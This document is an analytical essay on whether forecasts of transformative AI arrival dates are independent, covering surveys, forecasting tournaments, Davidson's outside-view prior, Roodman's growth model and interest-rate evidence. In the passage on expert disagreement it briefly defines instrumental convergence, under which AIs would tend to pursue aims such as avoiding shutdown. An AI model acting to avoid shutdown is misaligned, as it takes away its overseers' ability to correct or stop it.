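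| Superforecasters, October 2022 | $6.3 million to the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that passes four set tests | 2060 |
| Epoch AI's weighted average of five models | $13.2 million in grants | Transformative AI | 2089 |
| Davidson's outside-view prior | Davidson wrote it for the foundation | Transformative AI | after 2100 |

A funder can still influence forecasts indirectly, because it decides which questions people are paid to spend years on. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, a subject it already considered urgent.

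The foundation did look for outside criticism. Simon and Vasco name six reviewers of the biological anchors report, besides an anonymous one. Two were at universities, and the other four had ties to AI safety or to a leading AI company: Rohin Shah worked on safety at DeepMind, Sam Bowman was visiting Anthropic, Jennifer Lin was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn had a grant for independent safety research. Davidson's prior had reviewers from further outside this community, including the philosopher Alan Hájek and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Reviewers from inside a community are less likely to question an assumption they share with the writer, though they can be tough critics, and Hobbhahn did object to Cotra's fixed growth rates. Review didn't prevent Cotra's largest error, her low estimate of algorithmic progress.

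### Karnofsky's case for acting anyway

Karnofsky conceded that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He had sometimes shared his sceptical readers' unease that the whole case seemed like a story clever people were telling themselves about their place in history. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had first picked up the arguments mostly, or perhaps entirely, from other people. When they took these arguments to AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. They wrote the foundation's reports partly to make the arguments more precise.

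He still thought people should act before a mature field of experts existed. Such a field could take decades to form, and he feared that transformative AI might arrive like a slow and much larger COVID-19 pandemic, which people could see coming if they looked at the best analysis available. He also expected wider attention to bring better criticism, since the people most able to refute the argument might think it too silly to answer. He argued that anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on something important, and he would accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to act early.

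Most of this is a case for acting under uncertainty, and it holds even if the dates are poor estimates. A government could sensibly prepare for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 without knowing whether the median should be 2060 or 2090. Only the point about criticism is relevant to whether the dates are right. An argument deserves more confidence if it has withstood serious criticism, but Karnofsky worried that the best critics hadn't yet engaged with this one.

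### How a community can share errors without copying

The simplest way for forecasts to become linked is for forecasters to read the same sources. Hadshar reproduces the reasoning of one team in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which supported early dates by citing Cotra, Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky's table. The team called Karnofsky's numbers "very thoughtful" because he had used several approaches, but two of those were Cotra's report and an earlier round of the same survey. The team had therefore listed both sources twice, once directly and once through Karnofsky, and any mistake in them would have affected its thinking twice, even if nobody adopted their dates.

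Shared concepts can have a similar effect. Forecasters who think of progress as growth in effective compute will look for evidence about chips and algorithms, and may overlook obstacles that don't fit this picture. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic concept in AI safety, which holds that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such concepts. The survey was about risk rather than dates, and it can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or being worried leads people to learn them.

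Selection into a field can produce agreement among its members even if they formed their views independently. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate when transformative AI will arrive, without influencing one another, and their answers are spread evenly from 5 to 65 years away. Those who expect it within 20 years have a 20% chance of going to work on AI safety, and everyone else has a 2% chance. About 50 of the 250 people who expect it within 20 years join the field, along with 15 of the other 750. More than three-quarters of the field then expects transformative AI within 20 years, compared with a quarter of the original group, and the median estimate is about 15 years away instead of 35.

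The field's members may still be right, because some may have joined after studying the evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it. But they would agree just as closely if a bad argument had persuaded them to join.

Forecasters may also consult the same few language models, whose errors Spiro found to be strongly correlated. Spiro looked for the models' influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Between the end of October 2022 and early February 2023, forecasts on these questions moved slightly towards the answers that the models would later give, but the crowd's movement towards the correct outcomes explained this shift. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and the February forecasts came before most forecasters had much time to start relying on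 ChatGPT.

### Dates from inside and outside AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) surveyed its attendees before it began. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to make them public. The milestone was AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody named a year after 2045.

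| Group | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| National security survey | General AI | 2032 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could do more than 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
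| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The safety leaders answered nearly the same question as the researchers did about the full automation of labour, but for 90% of jobs instead of all of them. Their answers are 83 years apart. Leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs makes the milestone much easier to reach, and AI improved enormously between the two surveys, so the difference in community may not explain the whole gap.

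The expert panel is a better comparison because it answered only about two months after the safety leaders. Its forecast date was 17 years later than theirs, even though its milestone doesn't require physical work, a requirement that several safety leaders said had made their own dates later. However, the Forecasting Research Institute set a high standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

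Selection probably accounts for part of the difference. In the discussion of the results, titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, argued that people who think general AI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. Another commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that the attendees held a wide range of views. That may be true of policy, but their dates were close together, with half of the safety leaders' medians falling within five years of one another. By one commenter's reading of the 2023 survey, the middle half of the researchers' medians for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

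People outside AI safety also forecast early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for the arrival of general AI was 2032. Selection into AI safety work is unlikely to explain that answer, though the respondents may have read the same news and essays as the safety leaders, and the two surveys may use different definitions of general AI.

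Forecasts from different communities can also shift in the same direction. Over nine months in 2025 and 2026, superforecasters on the expert panel raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale. The other experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups halved. Both groups had seen the same AI progress over that period, which is a simpler explanation than one group joining the other's circle.

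### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, put people from different communities into the same discussion. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups, before the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate. Participants could revise their forecasts after each discussion. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, for persuasive explanations and for predicting one another's forecasts.

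In one question, superforecasters and experts forecast the date of "advanced AI". To qualify, a single system had to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' final median was 2060. The experts' median was 2046, as was the median of the nine AI specialists among them.

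The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differ in the direction we would expect if shared membership influenced them. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. A reader quotes these figures in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But the groups also differed in expertise and in dropout rate, which was 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Comparing experts who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't would be a better test of whether membership affects forecasts.

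Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of argument, neither superforecasters nor experts had materially moved the other group's views. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the few AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters still finished 14 years away from the experts. Someone who saw only the superforecasters' final dates could easily overestimate how many independent judgements lay behind them.

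The groups' failure to converge would be stronger evidence against copying if the discussion had been better. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously and thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey had also spent so much time on LessWrong, a website where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent progress hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them. Other participants described slow written exchanges with people whose names they didn't know.

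Karger and colleagues suspect that people mainly looked for evidence that supported what they already believed. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk expected other participants' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. People could easily make that mistake if most of the people they talked to agreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions, so the tournament results don't show which group had the better date.

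### One community, three very different dates

Belonging to the same community doesn't determine a forecaster's date. The best evidence is *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, who were then at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI respectively. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, invited them to spend three hours on it, and each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. All three estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

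Kokotajlo had considered about six approaches in 2020, including expert surveys, market prices and outside-view priors, and had concluded that Cotra's was the best starting point, so their disagreement didn't come from using unrelated methods. But he put the computation needed for a transformative model a few powers of ten lower than she did. He also expected AI companies to build one while they could still scale up quickly by buying more of the chips already available. Cotra thought it more likely that they would first have to wait for the chip industry to expand. She had also noticed that useful products were arriving about two years later than she had imagined.

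Erdil's disagreement was about how far to trust this kind of model. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think Davidson's takeoff model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would probably have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of the model. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to such AI and expected a much longer wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the model implies an 85% chance of such AI within 40 years, and that the chance is only 15% if the model is wrong. Weighting the two possibilities equally gives a 50% chance within 40 years, which matches Erdil's median. Erdil therefore took the community's favourite kind of model seriously, but his median was still 27 years later than that of Cotra, who relied on it more heavily.

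Three people who knew one another's arguments gave forecasts that spanned a tenfold range, which is hard to explain if people in the community simply adopt a shared date. But people who disagree about the date can still make correlated errors. All three said they would expect AI much sooner if it became much better at transferring skills between tasks. If a misleading test result had convinced them that this had happened, all three would have wrongly moved their dates earlier.

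The people Cotra chose to trust also came mostly from one network. Her list of those who had been closer to the truth than she was in 2020 included Shulman, Karnofsky, Christiano, two Anthropic founders, and Danny Hernandez, whose paper had supplied her main evidence on algorithmic progress. Choosing advisers by their record is sensible, but when they know one another and read the same work, their records may not be independent either.

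## Have forecasters always placed human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years away?

Forecasters from different communities could still agree if people in general tend to place human-level AI the same comfortable number of years away. Yudkowsky suspected something like this of the biological anchors report, because its median was about thirty years away and he thought forecasts of strong AI usually are. An older version of the complaint puts the figure at fifteen to twenty-five years.

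Suppose five forecasters in 1970 all name 1990 as the date for human-level AI, five in 1990 all name 2010, and five in 2010 all name 2030. The first two dates have proved wrong, and after forty years of research the predicted date is still twenty years away. Forecasters who always answer "twenty years" would name 2030 whether AI was nearly finished or a century away, so by Bayes' rule their agreement would not change the odds of any particular date.

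### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked whether published predictions tend to place human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years away. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the date given a 50% probability if there was one and the middle of any range. If a forecaster had given a date only for a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

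The study counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of them (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). If the dates had fallen evenly over the following 75 years, a ten-year band would have held only about 13% of them, so forecasters do seem to have some preference for this distance. Armstrong and Sotala called it weak evidence. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the band, and expert predictions were often fifty years apart, so this preference can't make forecasters agree very closely.

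Researchers may prefer dates about twenty years off because such dates make their work sound relevant and can't be proved wrong during their current careers. A rival explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. But in the 55 cases where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The law also implies that older people should predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the predicted wait.

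Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. This fitted their view that experts should be bad at forecasting AI, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters rarely find out quickly. Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied the same approach to five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field.

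### What survived the reanalysis

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the conclusion about experts came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala accept this. The column they had apparently used recorded how each person reached a prediction, and "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Experts who gave a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

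Armstrong compared the distances again with predictors grouped by the work they did. AI Impacts also cleaned the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, predictions that one person had repeated within ten years, and large surveys that the original had counted as single predictions, which left 65 entries. The table combines Armstrong's shares with the median dates from the cleaned collection.

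| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency is weak among ordinary AI researchers. About 27% of their dates fall in that band, compared with the 20% expected if dates were spread evenly over 75 years, and with about two dozen people that difference is only one or two predictions. The tendency is much clearer among futurists and people who had chosen to work on general AI.

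The argument from failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates with an example. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. For all the predictions together to have the same mix of lengths as the failures, forecasters in 2010 would have to behave differently, for example by adding six ten-year predictions, three twenty-year ones and no thirty-year ones. So if the failures look like the whole collection, newer forecasters have probably behaved differently from older ones.

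Comparing old and new predictions avoids this problem. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions of years until human-level AI. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for the forecast date to move back. The six predictions made before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, of the time. The predicted wait may therefore have grown after the early years.

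Forecasters could keep human-level AI a constant distance away without being careless, because, as AI Impacts points out, some reasonable priors look the same after time has passed. Somebody who gives AI a 3% chance of arriving each year, and learns nothing new, will always have a median about 23 years away. With the simple version of Davidson's prior that starts from 1 in 100, the median date recedes even faster. It was 99 years away in 1956 and is 169 years away now, because each year of failure is a reason to think the problem is hard. Forecasters using either prior would be rational, but if several of them used the 3% rule, they would agree because of the rule, and their agreement would add no evidence about the date.

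### How optimistic were the early researchers?

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, checked original sources to see whether AI had a history of hype. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, though in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact. Ten years later, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained at least one error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

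The mathematician I. J. Good fits the complaint much better. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines to set off an explosion in science in 1978, 16 years ahead. By 1970 his date had slipped by 16 years, and he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years ahead.

Most computer scientists were more cautious than Good. In a 1972 survey of British and American researchers in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Published forecasts then nearly stopped. Muehlhauser notes that the MIRI collection has only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which were programs for narrow commercial tasks. The collection has too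 few predictions from these years to show how far away forecasters in 1980 or 1990 typically placed human-level AI.

The sample is also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and an interview series from 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had also created LessWrong, where most of those interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from another community, such as machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts. Some of the similarity between the predictions may therefore come from forecasters belonging to the same communities rather than from a general human tendency to forecast this way.

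### Asking the same question again

Repeated surveys are a better test, because the organisers decide whom to ask and keep the question nearly the same. If forecasters always place human-level AI the same number of years away, their predicted date should move one year later with each year that passes. The last column of the table shows the date this pattern would have produced.

| Forecast | Period | Change in the 50% date | Date at a constant distance |
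|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI researchers | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 2067 |
| HLMI, AI researchers | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 2061 |
| FAOL, AI researchers | 2016 to 2022 | 2136 to 2164 | 2142 |
| FAOL, AI researchers | 2022 to 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | 2165 |
| HLMI, researchers asked twice | 2016 to 2019 | 2062 to 2076 | 2065 |
| General AI, Metaculus | January 2022 to June 2025 | 2055 to 2033 | 2058 |

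The first four rows come from Grace and colleagues. For HLMI, the distance fell by 21 years, from 45 in 2016 to 24 in 2023. Seven of those years are the time that passed between the two forecasts. The other fourteen are a revision, because the researchers moved their forecast date from 2061 to 2047. If the distance had stayed at 45 years, the 2023 forecast would have been 2068.

FAOL behaved differently at first. Between 2016 and 2022 its date moved 28 years later, whereas a constant distance would have moved it only six. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date for HLMI was 14 years later than before. Researchers surveyed for the first time in 2019 gave 2060, about the same as the 2016 result. So a sceptic who looked at FAOL in 2022, or at the people asked twice, would have had good reason to think the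 forecast dates were moving further away.

Then both survey dates moved much earlier in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records an even larger change on Metaculus, where the forecast time until general AI fell from 33 years to 8 in three and a half years. Forecasters who repeat a fixed number of years out of habit would not have made these changes. The forecasters reacted to the news, though perhaps too strongly.

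Forecasts for particular tasks are more mixed. Of the 18 tasks for which researchers forecast dates in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023. The original forecasts had erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists folding laundry among the tasks that researchers expected AI to do as well as people by mid-2021 but that it could not yet do. It dates AI's ability to write simple Python programs to 2021, five years earlier than researchers had expected.

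A habit of naming dates 15 to 25 years away can't explain the 2021 match either, because the biological anchors date was 34 years away and the survey date was 39. A looser habit of naming a date a few decades away could have contributed, and the early surveys don't rule that out.

In the newest survey, from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050. That is 24 years away, the same distance as HLMI in 2023. The superforecasters' date of 2047 was 21 years away, and both distances are within the band that Armstrong and Sotala identified. But the panel contained different people and answered a different question, so the match with 2023 may well be a coincidence. If the panel answers again in 2028, a median of 2052 would fit the pattern of a constant distance, while 2050 or earlier would count against it.

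### Are forecasts of one or two years a new version?

The shortest current forecasts are far below the old range of fifteen to twenty-five years. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and half of the respondents to a forecasting survey that Epoch AI analysed expected HLMI by 2030. The usual explanation for the twenty-year habit is that it protects forecasters from being proved wrong. That explanation does not fit these shorter forecasts, since a prediction for 2027 can be checked within about thirteen months.

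Forecasters might still have a habit of predicting a shorter wait. In the MIRI collection, public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts thought this might be because people mostly publish their more surprising views. Some near-term forecasts have also moved later, including Metaculus's date of January 2026 for weakly general AI.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved earlier since the end of 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from about four years away to 15 months away. If it had stayed about four years away, the median would have moved to the middle of 2030.

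Current forecasters also make many predictions that people can check along the way, which Good and his contemporaries seldom did. The respondents in Epoch AI's analysis were mostly accurate about how AI would score a year later on tests related to AI research. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who expected too much. The abilities they predicted within six months did arrive, but generally took six to 18 months. This record covers abilities well short of transformative AI, so it can't show that transformative AI will arrive when predicted.

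A single missed date in 2027 wouldn't settle the question. *AI 2027*'s forecasters wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year", and someone who gives 2027 a 60% chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten. It would help if they published now the date they would give in January 2028 if the milestone had not arrived, and the results that would make them add five years instead of one. If they then postponed the date by a year or two at a time regardless of the results, their forecasts would start to look like Good's in the 1960s.

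## Do methods that do not rest on AI trends give the same dates?

If forecasters have misread the trends in computing power and AI performance, a method that ignores those trends might give a different date. Three such methods give results that are far apart. An outside-view prior, based on the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build general AI, has a median after 2100. A growth model that extends the history of the world economy has a median of 2047. A group of economists infers investors' expectations from interest rates. This method doesn't give a median, but rates in 2023 were too low for investors to have been confident of transformative AI within 30 to 50 years.

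### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built general AI yet, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. They hear nothing about what existing AI can do. Their chance of success in the next trial is:

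1 / (1/f + n)

Here f is the chance that the very first trial succeeds and n is the number of failures since. Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's formula. Davidson's central value for f was 1/300. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance for the following year is 1 in 364. To find the chance for the 16 years to 2036, we multiply the yearly chances of failure:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

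Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves about a 4% chance of success.

The 64 years of failure hardly matter in this calculation, since they only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 gives success an even chance of coming within 299 years, so 64 years without it is no surprise. Davidson concluded that a long record of failure is a poor reason to dismiss early dates. People who give general AI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

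The result therefore depends mostly on f, which Davidson estimated by comparing general AI with other difficult projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and eventually built, in a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from this list, he thought the comparison supported values of f between 1/3000 and 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transformed work and society suggested a value below 1/130. Mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but resemble AI least, suggested about 1/170. Davidson called all these arguments "fairly weak" and preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of general AI by 2036.

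He also said that he sometimes adjusted the inputs when they led to a probability of general AI that he considered unreasonable. So a modeller's expectations can influence the results of this method too, even though it uses no data on AI performance.

### How AI trends return to the prior

The published estimate of 8% by 2036 is about twice the estimate from calendar years alone. Counting only calendar years gives a year with ten AI researchers the same weight as a year with ten thousand, so Davidson tried two other definitions of a trial.

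| What counts as a trial | Chance by 2036 | Range | Trends it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5% to 9% | None |
| A 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers | 8% | 2% to 15% | Growth of AI research |
| A 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run | 15% | 2% to 25% | Price of computation and spending on it |

The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%. If trials are percentage increases in research, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. There have then been 159 failures instead of 64, which lowers the chance per trial. But the 16 years to 2036 also contain 40 trials, and the extra trials more than make up for the extra failures:

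40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

The version of Davidson's forecast that counts computation reuses much of Cotra's biological anchors model. Davidson took his forecast of computing prices from a draft of Cotra's report, along with its upper figure for spending, $100 billion on a single training run by 2036. To compare the value of research and computation, he used Hernandez and Brown's result on image classifiers, which was also Cotra's main evidence on algorithms. He then raised this version's estimate from about 10% to 15% by considering how much computation a human lifetime and all of evolution required.

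Davidson initially gave a weight of 30% to each of the three definitions and the remaining 10% to general AI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of versions that had made success before 2020 likely, and arrived at about 8%. Only the calendar-year version is independent of AI trends, and even that comes from the same circle of people. Davidson thanks Cotra, Karnofsky, Roodman and Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, for their comments.

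He also noted that the method ignores the obvious fact that AI in 2021 was nowhere near general. A reader who was sure that nobody would succeed by 2025 could count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those failures have now happened, so 4.6% is the better figure to compare with current forecasts, provided that research and computation grew about as fast as he assumed.

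### Extending the history of the world economy

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over most of history, world output has doubled faster as it has grown larger, whereas under exponential growth every doubling would take the same time. A larger economy can support more people and more invention, and new technology raises output again. If that pattern continued, output would become infinite within a finite time, as on the superexponential curve for time horizons. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death, and his model still made this explosion almost certain. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The range of 2043 to 2065 in Karnofsky's table comes from this model.

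The early data are very uncertain. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so for most of history the series consists largely of population estimates. He quotes the historians who compiled a widely used set of these estimates, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

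The recent data are much better, but the model fits them badly. Roodman tested it by fitting it to the years before a given date and simulating the years that followed. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than in the simulations. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, whereas the curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of more than 6% a year by 2019.

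An older forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve that fit past world population and found that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

According to a report from Open Philanthropy on explosive growth, the acceleration stopped because people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier in the late 19th century. Higher output then no longer produced more people to invent things, and capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating without them. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

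AI could restart the acceleration if machines did the work of the missing people, because a richer economy could build more machines. But the date of the explosion would then depend on when such machines arrived, and the growth model includes no information about that. It would have given about the same date if AI research had stopped in 1990. It is therefore close to a coincidence that 2047 lies within ten years of Cotra's original median.

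Roodman thought the model showed that the world economy was less stable than standard theory suggests, and that AI was the most plausible cause of another growth explosion, but he didn't present 2047 as a forecast for AI. A later version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), still gives a median of 2047. He compared this with the reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. His work is a good answer to someone who thinks explosive growth is too strange to consider, but it gives little reason to prefer 2045 to 2085 as the date for transformative AI.

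### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

Investors have money at stake and most have no connection with AI forecasting, so their expectations could be useful independent evidence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that long-term interest rates reveal those expectations. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. A common simple version of the theory is:

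r = ρ + γg + d

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

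Long-term bonds should react much less than this, because investors are unsure whether the explosion will happen. The table shows the yearly real return on a 30-year bond bought at the end of 2026, assuming growth stays at 2% through 2045 and may then jump to 30%.

| Chance of explosive growth after 2045 | Real return on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
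| 100% | 13.3% |

Even a 50% chance of the explosion adds only a little over two percentage points a year to the return on a 30-year bond. The bond's payment is worth almost nothing to someone who will be enormously rich, so investors pay for it only in case the explosion doesn't happen. At a 50% chance they pay about half the usual price, and the gain from that discount is spread over 30 years. The effect of a 10% chance would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary movements of the bond market.

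Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first presented the argument in a post, where they observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Under the assumptions in the table, low rates are good evidence that investors as a group put the chance of explosive growth by the 2040s below 50%, but the rates can't show that investors put it below 10%.

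Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates were usually followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries. But growth in these data varied by only a few percentage points, so applying the result to growth of 30% a year is a large extrapolation.

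There are also theoretical objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the goods we already have, a rich person has little use for another dollar. But if AI makes it possible to buy something new, such as an extra fifty years of healthy life, people may want to save for it. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may also save as a precaution. And those who fear extinction but aren't sure of it still have to repay their loans if the world survives.

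Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a fear of extinction would lower share prices. A boom in AI shares therefore doesn't show that investors expect transformative AI. They may just expect a few companies to become very profitable.

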